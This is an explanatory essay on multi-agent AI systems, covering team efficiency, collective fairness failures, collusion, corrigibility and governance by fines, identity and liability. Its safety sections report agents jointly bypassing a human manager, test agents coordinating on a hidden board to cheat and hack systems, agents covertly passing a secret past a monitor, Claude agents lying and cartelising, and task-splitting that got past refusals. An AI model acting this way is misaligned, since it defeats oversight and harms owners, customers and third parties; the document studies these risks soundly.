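The financial tasks divide into separate parts. One agent can read a company's official filings, another can read news about regulation, and a third can assess how a merger would affect operations. Each may read hundreds of pages, but the coordinator needs only a short summary from each. This loses little information, and no agent has to wait for another or undo its work.

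In the Minecraft tasks, a player makes objects from materials, and each step changes what is left for the next. A single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, placed the stone and made the wall. A team with a coordinator sent one agent to research the recipe, which takes no time to look up, and another to check the stock, which all the agents could see. Only a third agent did anything necessary. The agents used much of their budget telling each other things that a single agent would have known.

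Time spent coordinating can quickly cancel the gain from adding agents. Suppose a job takes one agent 60 minutes and divides perfectly, but each pair of agents needs a minute to compare notes, and only one pair can talk at a time. A team of *n* then takes 60/*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)/2 minutes. Four agents take 21 minutes, but twelve take 71, which is longer than one agent alone. Without comparing notes, twelve would finish in 5 minutes. If every step depends on the one before, extra agents add conversations without saving any time.

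Kim, Gu and colleagues also estimate that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The table shows this is only a rough guide. One kind of team gained slightly on office tasks, where a single agent already succeeded 63% of the time, and hardly any kind of team gained on command-line tasks, where a single agent succeeded 34% of the time. Their statistical model does better at ranking the arrangements, and picked the best one in 87% of cases not used to fit it.

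If the threshold is roughly right, teams should become less useful on any given task as models improve, which fits the individual-model view. But people usually give better models harder tasks, and those may start below the threshold again.

### Counting the extra work

Some teams beat a single agent only because they do more work. Kim, Gu and colleagues limited the total number of steps to make their comparison fair, but they report that the teams' token budgets were still 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's.

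Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, checked nine published studies for this problem. One of them, by Choi and colleagues, is a clear example. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and test, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a majority vote on the five agents' first answers, before they had read each other's, 74.7%. The improvement came from having five attempts, and the discussion reduced it.

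In the studies that allow the comparison, teams beat a single attempt 123 times, but 53 of those wins disappeared against an agent that made several attempts. Overall, teams scored 4.2 percentage points below such baselines. Even comparing equal numbers of attempts can favor the team, because its members also use tokens to read each other's answers. If an answer is about as long as the question, a debate with five agents and two rounds uses as many tokens as 20 separate attempts.

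Discussion can reduce accuracy because agents persuade each other of wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose a round of discussion corrects 30% of the agents who are wrong and misleads 10% of those who are right. If half the agents are right at the start, the share who are right rises to 60%, but if 90% are right at the start, it falls to 84%. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's model, the break-even point is the correction rate divided by the sum of the two rates, here 0.3/0.4, or 75%. This is one reason teams of stronger agents may gain less from discussion, although they might also be harder to mislead.

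A more basic limit is that agents who have all read the same text can't tell each other anything they couldn't have worked out themselves, so talking is just one way of using more computation on the problem. Agents with different information can learn from each other. Suppose three agents each hold a card with a randomly chosen 0 or 1 and have to say whether the total is odd. Two agents who combine their information can still only guess, but all three together can be certain of the answer. To get there, they have to share what they know and believe each other, and most of Anthropic's groups failed to do this.

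*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with several kinds of team, all with equal thinking budgets, on questions that needed several facts in sequence, such as the birthplace of a certain book's author. The single agent did as well as the teams or better. Teams became competitive when the single agent made poor use of a long text, the same problem that led Cognition to add a separate reviewer.

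Some evidence favours multiple agents. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that debate beat repeated attempts by 1.3 percentage points on a broad knowledge test called MMLU-Pro, with similar amounts of computing. A related method, in which models build on each other's answers, gained 2.7 points. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment on the same test, debate did 1.5 points worse. With differences this small, the choice of model and the way of counting computing could easily determine the result.

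In *WybeCoder* (2026), where agents write programs and prove them correct, the benefit of dividing work depended on the model. Splitting the proof among several agents helped Gemini 3 a good deal, but GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models did better working in sequence. A developer who finds that a team works well may therefore have to test it again after switching models.

### How large a team should be

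Frederick Brooks's 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looked for a similar effect in teams of agents that build web applications. The number of tokens used per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents and then rose again, but the total kept rising as teams grew. A customer who cares about the bill therefore needs some other reason to prefer eight agents to three.

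Speed can be a reason to use a swarm of agents. In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026), swarms of 5, 18 and 48 agents looked for ways to strengthen an exotic state of matter. Two agents working in isolation used 70 to 143 million tokens between them, while the largest swarms used nearly a billion. With the same number of tokens as the isolated agents, the five-agent swarms did at least as well, scoring 12.1 against 1.0 on one problem and 3.4 against 3.2 on another. The larger swarms were behind at that point, with 1.4 against 2.4 in one case. They pulled ahead only after using several times as many tokens, but they reached better final results in less time.

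A large team can therefore make sense even if it wastes a lot of effort, as long as the answer is valuable and wanted quickly. The best-known success of a large team fits this description quite well.

### The 10,000-agent proof

The account of how the agents worked comes mainly from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The problem is whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit. OpenAI divided its agents into groups whose members could message each other. The groups worked on different versions of the problem, some trying to prove that a breakdown can happen and others that it can't.

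Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, for fluids without friction, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other famous problems and gave them this result to build on. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used a programming agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others. The group that succeeded had received such help and had around 10,000 agents running at once. It produced the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model spent 17 more hours putting the proof into a form that a computer could check.

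The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. If there were 10,000 agents, each sent an average of about 270 messages, or three an hour, and wrote about 48,000 tokens per message. That many agents form nearly 50 million pairs, so if each message went to one agent, at least 94% of pairs never had direct contact. These averages are crude, because some agents may have talked constantly and others hardly at all, but they suggest that the agents worked separately for long stretches, with occasional contact.

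People also did some of the coordinating. They chose the versions of the problem, moved agents to the most promising one and decided when groups should learn from each other. The project was therefore closer to a large research laboratory with managers than to a society that organised itself. Because all the agents worked for the same employer towards the same goal, we learn little from the proof about whether agents with rival principals can cooperate.

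It's also unclear how much the team added. OpenAI used a new model that was much more capable than any it had released, and partway through replaced it with a version that had been trained further. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimates that the computing cost several million dollars. According to the article, the proof also relied heavily on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. A better model, a large budget and a good human idea might have been enough even with much less communication.

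Evans and colleagues could reasonably cite the proof as an early success for societies of agents. A supporter of better individual models could cite it too, since OpenAI began the effort because its new model had done so well in tests. OpenAI reports no run with a single agent, or with thousands of agents that couldn't message each other. The second kind of run, using the same model, starting ideas and 130 billion tokens, would be a much better test of how much the messages helped.

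## Do well-behaved agents make a well-behaved group?

A group of agents can work together efficiently and still do things that none of the agents' owners would accept. Developers mostly guard against this by testing one model at a time. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) found hardly any tests of groups in system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models.

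Testing agents one at a time is enough only if the group shares its members' good properties. It does share some. If no agent ever sends a password to a stranger, the group never does either, because it can act only through its members. But two agents could each send half of a password without either breaking the rule. Limits on totals, such as total spending, fail even more easily, because a hundred agents that each stay within a modest budget can together spend more than their owner has.

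### Two fair lenders in an unfair market

Suppose two lenders each approve 60% of the qualified borrowers in group A and 60% of those in group B. Both meet a common fairness standard called equal opportunity, which requires that qualified people have the same chance of approval in either group. In group A, the lenders decide independently, so both reject 16% of qualified borrowers (0.4 × 0.4), and the other 84% get at least one offer. In group B, the lenders always make the same decision, so only 60% get an offer.

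Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Fairness under Competition*, explain how two lenders that each seem fair could together produce an unfair result. In their example, each lender has plenty of data on group A and trains its own program to predict who will repay. Neither has enough data on group B, so both buy the same program from a third company. An inspector who examined either lender alone would find nothing wrong, but a qualified member of B is two and a half times as likely as a qualified member of A to be refused by both.

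If each lender wrongly rejects a share *β* of qualified borrowers, the chance that both reject the same person is *β*² + *ρβ*(1 − *β*), where *ρ* is the correlation between their decisions (0 if independent, 1 if identical). The gap between the groups is therefore *β*(1 − *β*) times the difference in correlation, or 24 percentage points in the example. The gap is largest, at 40 points, if the lenders never reject the same qualified member of A, so that everyone qualified in A gets a loan.

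Better predictions reduce the problem. If two equally accurate lenders each wrongly rejected only 5% of qualified borrowers, the gap could not exceed 5 points. This supports the view that improving individual systems improves the whole, although the lenders would have to be nearly perfect for the gap to disappear.

Differences in whom the lenders serve can produce the same gap. If both lenders serve all of group A but each serves a separate half of group B, the figures are again 84% and 60%, even if the lenders decide independently. Whether such a gap is unfair also depends on what borrowers need. In the first example, where both lenders serve everyone, qualified borrowers in both groups receive 1.2 offers on average, but in group B some get two and the rest get none. Group B is worse off if borrowers need only one loan, because a second offer then adds little. If a second offer were worth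 as much as the first, the two groups would be equally well off.

Surprisingly, making each lender fairer can make the market less fair. Suppose two lenders each wrongly reject 20% of qualified borrowers in group A and 10% in group B. They make identical decisions about borrowers in B, but their decisions in A are only partly correlated. With the right correlation, 90% of qualified borrowers in each group get a loan from at least one lender. A regulator then makes each lender reduce its error rate in A to 10%. Group B stays at 90%, while group A rises above it. Nobody has lost a loan, so the regulator might reasonably see this as an improvement.

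Another of Gradwohl and colleagues' examples is more worrying. One lender serves groups A and B, and a second serves only A and never makes a mistake. The first lender wrongly rejects some members of A, who then borrow from the second. If the first lender evens out its error rates by rejecting qualified members of B at the same rate, those people have no other lender.

To see how often fairness corrections backfire, Gradwohl and colleagues used records of about 890,000 Lending Club loans. The records don't include race or sex, so they compared people with and without a mortgage. When both lenders served everyone and trained their programs on only 300 loans, correcting the programs widened the market's gap between the two groups in roughly 80% of runs. With 100,000 loans, this happened in 16 to 30% of runs, depending on how the lenders differed. These figures count even tiny increases. In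 one run the paper describes, the gap rose from 0.02 to 0.44 percentage points. The experiment shows that correcting each lender is an unreliable way to correct the market, but it doesn't show that the market becomes very unfair.

Competition can also help. In a simulation in *Systemic Fairness* (2023), adding a second lender made the gap between groups smaller than it was for either lender alone. *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) examined whether several colleges with fair admissions would give all groups a fair chance of at least one place. It found that they would in some cases, but not in general. Inspecting each decision-maker is useful, but somebody also has to look at how their decisions combine.

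### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The lenders did not need to communicate or even know about each other. Other failures arise because agents respond to each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation sorts these into miscoordination among agents that share a goal, conflict among agents with different goals, and collusion among agents that are supposed to compete.

The foundation also lists seven conditions that make such failures more likely. Agents may have private information, or be unable to make promises that others can rely on. Errors can spread through a network, and agents that adapt to each other can set off feedback loops. Competition may favour ruthless agents. A group may develop abilities or aims that no member has, and attackers have more ways to break into a group than into a single agent. One condition can lead to several kinds of failure. For instance, private information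 can make allies duplicate each other's work and rivals misjudge each other in a negotiation.

In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Huang, Jiang and colleagues staged 15 such problems with language-model agents. In one, a test of coordination, an agent divided a report on the market for a new coffee shop among three others. All of them worked for the same client, but they duplicated some work in all 18 runs. The duplication was worst when the job suited two workers, because the agent in charge gave the third something to do anyway. It also tended to increase when the workers could see the client's original request, which is weak evidence against always following Yan's early advice to share as much context as possible.

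Their example of conflict is a prisoner's dilemma with five players. Five agents share a server with 20 units of computing power, and each requests between 2 and 8 units. If the total is above 20, the server divides every request by the square of the ratio of the total to 20. When all five ask for 4, each gets 4. When all ask for 8, the total is twice the limit, so each gets a quarter of its request, or 2. But if four agents ask for 4 and one asks for 8, that one gets about 5.6 and the others get about 2.8 each. An agent gets the most by asking for 8, whatever the others do.

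Agents whose instructions put their own results first overloaded the server the most. Telling them to put the limit first helped, but no set of instructions ended the overloading. When all the agents followed instructions to put their own results first, the group got less than it could have, and it is hard to say which agent was at fault.

Designers can also disagree about what counts as a failure. In a simulated warehouse, one agent fetched items and a faster one packed them, and the packer lost points while it waited. Packers running on Gemini 2.5 Flash started fetching items themselves in nine of ten runs, while those running on GPT-4o-mini never did. Huang and colleagues count fetching by a packer as abandoning its role, but many warehouse managers would consider it helpful.

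### How prices stay high without an agreement

Sellers can collude without meeting in secret. Suppose three sellers offer the same product, at a cost of 10 each. The customer buys from the cheapest, and sellers that tie for the lowest price share the profit. If all three charge 16, each earns 2 per round. A seller that drops its price to 15 wins the whole sale and earns 5. But if the others respond by cutting their prices to 10, nobody earns anything from then on. The first price cut gains the seller 3 once and loses it 2 in every later round, so it is unprofitable as long as the chance of another round is above 60%.

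Sellers' pricing programs can keep prices high without any seller proposing it. Each program only has to learn that when it cuts its price, the others cut theirs. Emilio Calvano and three co-authors showed in 2020 that fairly simple programs can learn this by trial and error. The programs in their simulated markets couldn't communicate, so an investigator would find no messages between them, yet they came to charge more than the competitive price. When one program cut its price, a temporary price war followed, and then prices gradually climbed back.

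Huang and colleagues tested language models in a market like the one above, with three sellers, a cost of 10 and ten rounds. They counted a run as collusion if prices rose over time or stayed at 15 or more. The table shows how collusion depended on the sellers' instructions.

| Instructions | Runs with collusion |
|---|---|
| Maximise total profit | 1 of 5 |
| The same, and value long-term returns | 0 of 5 |
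| The same, with a patient, long-term personality | 3 of 5 |

With five runs per version, the differences between versions could easily be chance. The test is also weak evidence on whether language models can collude without communicating, because the sellers could send each other a short message in every round. Anthropic's later experiment is better evidence that they can, because its sellers matched each other's prices on a public board without a direct channel.

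Agents can also team up against another agent, though the harm isn't always clear. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, three agents each had a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. They shared 20 hours of cheap computing, after which the price rose and none could afford its second stage. An agent that finished a stage could move another to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, the first agent finished its first stage and then moved the third agent to the front, never the second. If the first and third agents kept helping each other, they could finish both their jobs in exactly 20 hours, while the second agent finished nothing.

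This was bad for the second agent. But if all three agents had kept to the queue, they would have used 18 cheap hours on their first stages, and none could have finished its job. With the alliance, two jobs were completed. A fairer rule would have to decide which agent to leave out, because there were never enough cheap hours for all three.

Some forms of collusion seem harder. Huang and colleagues asked one agent to pass a secret number to another while a third blocked any message that seemed to contain numbers. The pair failed in all ten runs because the hints were either obvious enough to block or too vague to understand. Both agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, which is far weaker than current models, so the result is only slightly reassuring.

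### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

Safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. According to an influential argument from 2017, an agent will be corrigible if it is unsure what people want. Suppose an agent can launch an advertisement immediately or ask a manager first. A manager who always judges correctly will stop an advertisement that would lose money and approve one that would make money, so asking can only help. But a fallible manager may stop a good advertisement, so asking helps only if the agent is uncertain enough about its own judgment.

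Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, show that two agents can each pass this test alone but fail it together. In their main example, each agent controls one advertisement for the same firm. Each expects its own advertisement to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, though both are very uncertain. If both advertisements run, the firm splits its budget between them 40 to 60 and earns the weighted average of what each would have earned alone. The manager knows the true values but often makes mistakes, and would approve an advertisement worth 1 only 73% of the time.

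If the other advertisement is definitely cancelled, each agent prefers to ask, because it expects 0.49 from asking and 0.48 from launching. The table shows what happens when both are possible. In each cell, the first number is what agent 1 expects the firm to earn, and the second is what agent 2 expects.

| | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 launches |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 asks | 0.39, 0.40 | −0.18, 0.39 |
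| Agent 1 launches | 0.41, 0.03 | −0.10, 0.10 |

In both columns, agent 1 does better by launching. Agent 2 then also does better by launching, because it expects 0.10 instead of 0.03. Both therefore bypass the manager, although each expects a better result if both ask. They bypass the manager because asking would let the manager run only the other advertisement, which the asking agent expects to lose money. Neither agent is selfish, since both want the firm to earn as much as possible.

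Well-behaved agents don't always make a well-behaved group. If the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, a group of any size is corrigible exactly when each member is. Problems arise when one agent's action changes the value of another's. In the paper's model, an agent with typical uncertainty asks first if it expects its action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5, so an agent that expects 0.4 will ask. If acting alongside another agent adds 0.15, the expected value rises to 0.55, and the agent will act without asking.

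Agrawal and colleagues call simple addition a "knife-edge" case because they found failures under several other ways of combining actions. That term may be too strong, since a small bonus only affects agents that were already close to acting. An agent that expected 0.1 would still ask. Their definition of incorrigible also includes agents that switch themselves off without asking, which is inconvenient but much less frightening than overriding a manager.

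The model also doesn't let its agents talk or learn from their disagreement, though they know they disagree. If they could compare their reasons, they might agree to ask. Another remedy is a better overseer. If the manager never made mistakes, asking would never be worse than launching, however the two advertisements affected each other. The result proves that testing each agent's willingness to accept correction is not enough, but it doesn't show how often real agents would fail this way.

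### What agents lose or copy when they work together

Agents may also stop asking questions when they work in a team. When Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o an ambiguous request, such as planning a trip to Springfield, a name several cities share, it asked what the user meant. They then put the same model into teams, where one agent interpreted requests and others made bookings or traded shares. In 12 runs, none of the teams asked for clarification. In the Springfield case, the planning agent chose one of the cities, and the booking agents went ahead without questioning it. Nobody had told the agents to check ambiguous requests, and doing so might well have fixed this.

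Agents can also give another agent's opinion too much weight. In a simulated clinic, one agent recommended the treatment that medical guidelines supported, and another, playing a biased senior doctor, recommended a worse one. Two other agents checked the plan and wrote the final version. They chose the right treatment in all ten runs when nothing marked the doctor as an authority. When their instructions described the doctor as highly experienced, they chose the wrong one in all ten, even though the instructions also warned that authorities can be wrong.

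Social pressure doesn't explain every bad group decision. In a third experiment, agents judged a false news story, and a summarising agent gave the wrong verdict in six of ten runs. In four of those six, more agents had called the story fake than true, which doesn't fit Huang and colleagues' suggestion that the summarising agent followed the majority. It seems to have been a poor judge, and replacing it might have helped more than changing how the group discussed the story.

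Huang and colleagues conclude that safeguards on individual agents can't prevent these problems by themselves. Their experiments make this plausible, but the researchers ran most conditions only three to ten times and designed the situations to provoke trouble. The models they name are also well behind current ones.

In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested agents in a more natural setting for *Agents of Chaos*, giving six OpenClaw agents email accounts, long-term memory and a shared chat system. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. One researcher persuaded an agent to adopt rules that the researcher could later change. The agent followed harmful additions about half the time at first, and tried to get other agents to shut down. When other agents asked about the rules, it sent them a link to the rules and explained them, so the others could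 have made the same mistake.

Agents could also make each other more cautious. A researcher separately asked two agents to move a file, and one refused while the other agreed. When they later read each other's summaries, the agent that had refused warned the other that the request looked like manipulation, and the other promised to refuse in future. Shapira and colleagues found no record of this promise in the second agent's memory, so the change may not have lasted. Another agent refused repeated requests to broadcast malicious instructions to other agents.

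In the most instructive case, a researcher wrote to two agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rejected the claim, which looked like a success, and one welcomed the other's agreement as "good redundancy". But both had checked the claim through the same account, which might have been stolen. If the warning had been true, the impostor could have reassured them both.

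The lending formula also shows how much such redundancy helps. If each of two checkers misses 10% of attacks, 1% of attacks get past both when their errors are independent, but 5.5% do when the correlation between their errors is 0.5.

Shapira and colleagues set out to find weaknesses, not to estimate how common they are. They also ignored OpenClaw's advice against letting several people use one agent. Their cases show that agents can spread both good and bad habits, but not which spread faster.

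### The incidents of 2025 and 2026

Three real incidents show that these problems also occur outside experiments. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude agents for espionage. The hackers had split the work into pieces that looked harmless, so agents that would have refused the whole task carried out parts of it. This is the divided password on a larger scale. Because people planned the operation, it is evidence that good members can make a harmful group, but not that they will do so by themselves.

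The other two incidents happened during security tests. The OpenAI agents that found each other on a secret message board also broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pressed the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. Agents in test runs that were meant to be independent had also coordinated with each other.

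Anderson, who works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that being in a group made OpenAI's agents behave worse. Some cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue the attack. They also used methods that others had shared, so they may have succeeded where a single agent would have failed. OpenAI had once cleared the message board without realizing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again.

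Anderson acknowledges that the board may instead have brought together agents that were misbehaving anyway, since an agent was unlikely to find it unless it was already looking for ways to cheat on the test. In that case, the remarks about peers may have been excuses. This could also explain why there is no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the attack. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare agents that read the board with similar agents that had the same opportunities to cheat but couldn't read it.

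The conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse security tasks. In August, it was unclear how much training in good behaviour the models had received, and outside investigations were still under way. The incident shows what agents with few safeguards can do together, but it's a poor guide to how often ordinary agents would do it.

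The more convincing of Anderson's two broader lessons is that copies of a model may all go wrong at the same time, because they read the same message or work in the same environment. A company could find no sign of a lasting hidden aim in any agent and still face thousands of agents misbehaving at once. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring agents with a different model, preferably from another model family.

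The more speculative lesson is that groups of rogue agents will tend to have ambitious goals, since an agent with a modest goal has less need of help. The behavior of OpenAI's agents only partly supports this. They seem to have looked for others mainly when they were stuck, but as a group they never aimed for more than the answers to their test.

### When the fault lies in the training

People who want to align individual systems first can point out that several of these failures have causes inside the agents. OpenAI believes its agents deferred to each other partly because it had trained them to work under another agent's direction. If so, different training might have prevented much of the trouble.

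The clearest example comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing businesses. According to Anderson, Claude often lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training in business tasks and training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. When it left both out of Claude Opus 4.8's training, the behaviour disappeared.

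This is good evidence that putting capable agents in a market doesn't inevitably produce a cartel. The rules of the simulation had not changed, but the group behaved better because its members were better. It would be useful to know which of the two kinds of training was responsible, and whether collusion would return in a market where it was more profitable.

Other failures are harder to trace to individual agents. Retraining either lender would not reveal that both bought the same program, and the agents that overloaded the server were following instructions most owners would consider reasonable. Anderson also cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model working alone.

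Even the cartel appeared only when Claude was among other agents. A developer that tested Claude alone could have missed it, because Claude would have had nobody to collude with. Some of the training that Anthropic removed to fix the problem was also there to stop other agents from exploiting Claude, so an agent without it may be more honest but easier to cheat. A developer would have to test it against dishonest agents to find out.

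## Can rules govern groups of agents, and who should write them?

Anthropic stopped Claude from forming cartels by changing how it trained the model. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) left the models unchanged and changed the rules of the market instead. A written ban on collusion had almost no effect, but fines changed the agents' behaviour a great deal.

### Two firms and a fine

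The trial used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as output rises. Two agents each ran a firm that could make products A and B. In the earlier experiment that the trial copied, the price of a product was 100 minus half the number of units on sale. One firm made A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and the other had the opposite costs.

If each firm maximizes its own profit given what the other makes, it produces about 47 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If the firms instead divide the market, and each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, the price is 70 and each earns 1,800. They can do this without exchanging messages, because each can see what the other produces.

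The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in pairs of the same model and in mixed pairs. In one version, they only maximised profit. In another, their instructions also banned collusion and dividing the market. The last version replaced the ban with enforcement by a program that checked the public output figures for signs of market division. The program could warn a firm, fine it 35% of its profit for the round, raise the fine to 75% and then 100% for repeated offences, and then suspend it from the market. Firms that went back to competing could regain good standing. A public document set out these rules, and nobody could change it during a run. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call it a governance graph because it maps every status a firm can have, such as "warned" or "fined", and the permitted moves between them.

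The table shows the results, with 90 runs for each version.

| Rules | Average severity of collusion (0 to 4) | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 50% |
| Written ban | 3.0 | 44% |
| Enforced rules | 1.8 | 6% |

Enforcement reduced collusion in all six pairings of models. Pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with the written ban than without it, but this could be chance, since there were only 15 runs per version.

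The fines worked by making it less profitable to divide the market. Dividing the market earns each firm an extra 356 a round, while a 35% fine takes 630 of its 1,800, so the practice becomes unprofitable once the program fines the firm in more than about 56% of rounds. Reading the rules was not enough to make the agents comply, and the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines across 81 of the 90 runs.

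The trial is weaker evidence that customers would gain. The severity score measures how the firms divide production, not the price they charge. In the earlier experiment, firms often settled at about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. The price would then be 57.50, lower than under ordinary competition, but the run would still be scored as severe collusion. The enforcement program also monitored much the same patterns as the score and told the agents each round what it was monitoring, so they may have learned to avoid those patterns rather than to compete. Total profits fell by 16%, but the fines probably account for part of that.

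### Sharing a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) had earlier tested whether agents would restrain themselves without an enforcer. In its simulation, GovSim, five agents share a resource, such as fish in a lake. Each month, the agents decide simultaneously how much to take, then talk freely. A run lasts 12 months unless the resource collapses first.

Suppose the lake holds up to 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left each month double by the next, up to that limit. Five agents can each take 10 tonnes a month forever. If each takes 12, they leave 40 tonnes, which grow to 80. The next month they leave 20, which grow to 40, and in the third month they empty the lake. Each agent gains only two extra tonnes in each of the first two months.

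All but the most powerful models of the time failed to sustain the resource, and even the best had a survival rate below 54%. One possible reason is that the agents couldn't foresee the results of their actions. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes an extra instruction that tells agents how much each can take before the stock shrinks. This can help agents that can't calculate the limit themselves, but it gives an agent no reason to stop if it already understands the limit and expects the others to overfish anyway.

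There seem to be no published GovSim results for the strongest models of 2026. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026) used older models such as GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. Evidence from other experiments is mixed. Some of Anthropic's agents flooded a shared system with requests, while copies of Mythos 5 nearly always ended a fight over a shared machine with a truce. The Cournot trial used small, fast models from 2025, so nobody knows how well its fines would work on the best current agents, which might be quicker to see the point of the rules or to find ways around them.

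### A name, a reputation and someone to sue

Agents on the open internet can often escape a fine by coming back under a new name, as the fishing crews could but the firms in the Cournot trial could not. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that agents' identities are transient and that dismissal doesn't deter them.

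Reputation systems also fail if one owner can register many agents. Suppose a dishonest supplier registers four agents, A, B, C and D, and the first three report excellent dealings with D. The shop chain's purchasing agent looks D up, finds three good references and places an order. If each registration had to name a verified owner, the reputation system could identify that all three references came from agents with the same owner as D and ignore them. Reid and colleagues add that language models tend to give praise too much weight when they summarise agents' reports about each other. They found no reputation system in use that had solved both problems.

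The technical standards for digital credentials already exist, but no widely trusted body issues them to agents. Let's Encrypt, a free service, largely solved a similar problem for websites by automatically issuing the certificates that browsers check. Withdrawing a credential is harder than issuing one, because the issuer may not know who relies on it. Many systems therefore use credentials that expire quickly, but these don't suit an agent that runs for months.

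*Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) reports that GLEIF, which oversees identification codes for companies, and FIDO, an industry group for secure log-ins, are developing ways to verify AI agents and get human approval for their actions. Governments also need to identify their own agents. The US official Doug Cossa said in August that federal agencies had no unified system for doing so, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

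*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) examines how identifying agents would affect the people behind them. If every purchase by a person's agent carried the same traceable number, shops could combine their records and learn a lot about that person. A number that only a registrar could trace to its owner, and only after a complaint, would prevent much of this tracking while still giving a cheated supplier someone to sue.

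Knowing who owns an agent doesn't settle every dispute. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000, then realises it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit. The agent checked its authority only once, when negotiations began a few days earlier, and closes a deal above the new limit. The seller had no way of knowing the limit had changed. The company should probably bear the loss, since it could have prevented the mistake most easily. Such disputes would be rarer if rules required agents to check their authority again just before closing a deal, or allowed a short cooling-off period.

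### When a group might itself be responsible

Liability is harder to assign when nobody made a mistake. The two lenders that bought the same program each passed inspection, but together they refused many qualified borrowers. In the October interview *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), Christian List, a philosopher who helped develop the theory of group agency, calls this kind of problem a responsibility gap, meaning that a harm has occurred but nobody can trace it to any person's action.

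Companies create such gaps too, and the law fills some of them by holding the company itself liable even if no employee is. List thinks this makes sense because a company can be an agent in its own right. A group is an agent if it has a representation of its environment, has goals, and can act on its environment to pursue those goals. A crowd moving through a square is not an agent, although it may behave in ways that none of its members intended.

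By this standard, the two lenders are not a group agent, because they have no common goal. OpenAI's 10,000 mathematical agents come much closer, because they had a common goal and shared their results, although staff did some of the organising. The agents that met on a secret message board may also qualify, since they pooled what they knew to get the answers to their test. But OpenAI owned all the agents in both cases, so there was no need to hold the group responsible instead of the company. A real gap in responsibility would require a lasting group whose agents have many owners, and no clear example seems to exist yet.

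Meeting List's three conditions also can't be enough for responsibility, because a thermostat arguably meets them and nobody would hold it legally responsible. To be liable, a group must at least be able to understand a rule and change its behaviour because of it, and it must have something to lose. List notes that a court can take a company's assets and asks what it could take from an AI system.

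The Argentine government has considered giving AI-run corporations legal status. If a group of agents could be held liable but owned nothing, its owners could avoid paying for the harm it did, so such a law would need to require assets or insurance. In most cases, it would be simpler to divide the cost of the harm among the owners of the agents that took part, according to how much each gained. That would work for sellers whose agents kept prices high, but less well for the lenders, who may have gained nothing.

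### Where one owner's authority ends

Who can make rules depends partly on who owns the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings.

| Setting | Example | Who can enforce rules |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | A company's own programming agents | That organisation |
| Several organisations accept common rules | Sellers' pricing agents in an online marketplace | The members together, or the marketplace's operator |
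| Open environment | An agent dealing with strangers on the web | Nobody for all agents, though some may accept shared standards |

Companies told Reid and colleagues in mid-2026 that they rarely connected agents on purpose, so most of today's rules only have to work in the first setting. Even Walmart's negotiating agents still deal with human suppliers. But a company can end up in another setting without noticing. For example, it may build a customer-service agent for people and test it on people, and then a customer sends an OpenClaw agent to ask for a refund.

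Designed rules look most promising in the middle setting. Each member of a marketplace could sign a record of what its agents did, which would help others reconstruct a failed deal. The operator could test everyone's agents together before letting them trade, and halt trading automatically if supposedly independent prices start to move together. No member could carry out these measures alone, since it can't inspect its rivals' agents. The operator can require them because it can expel anyone who refuses.

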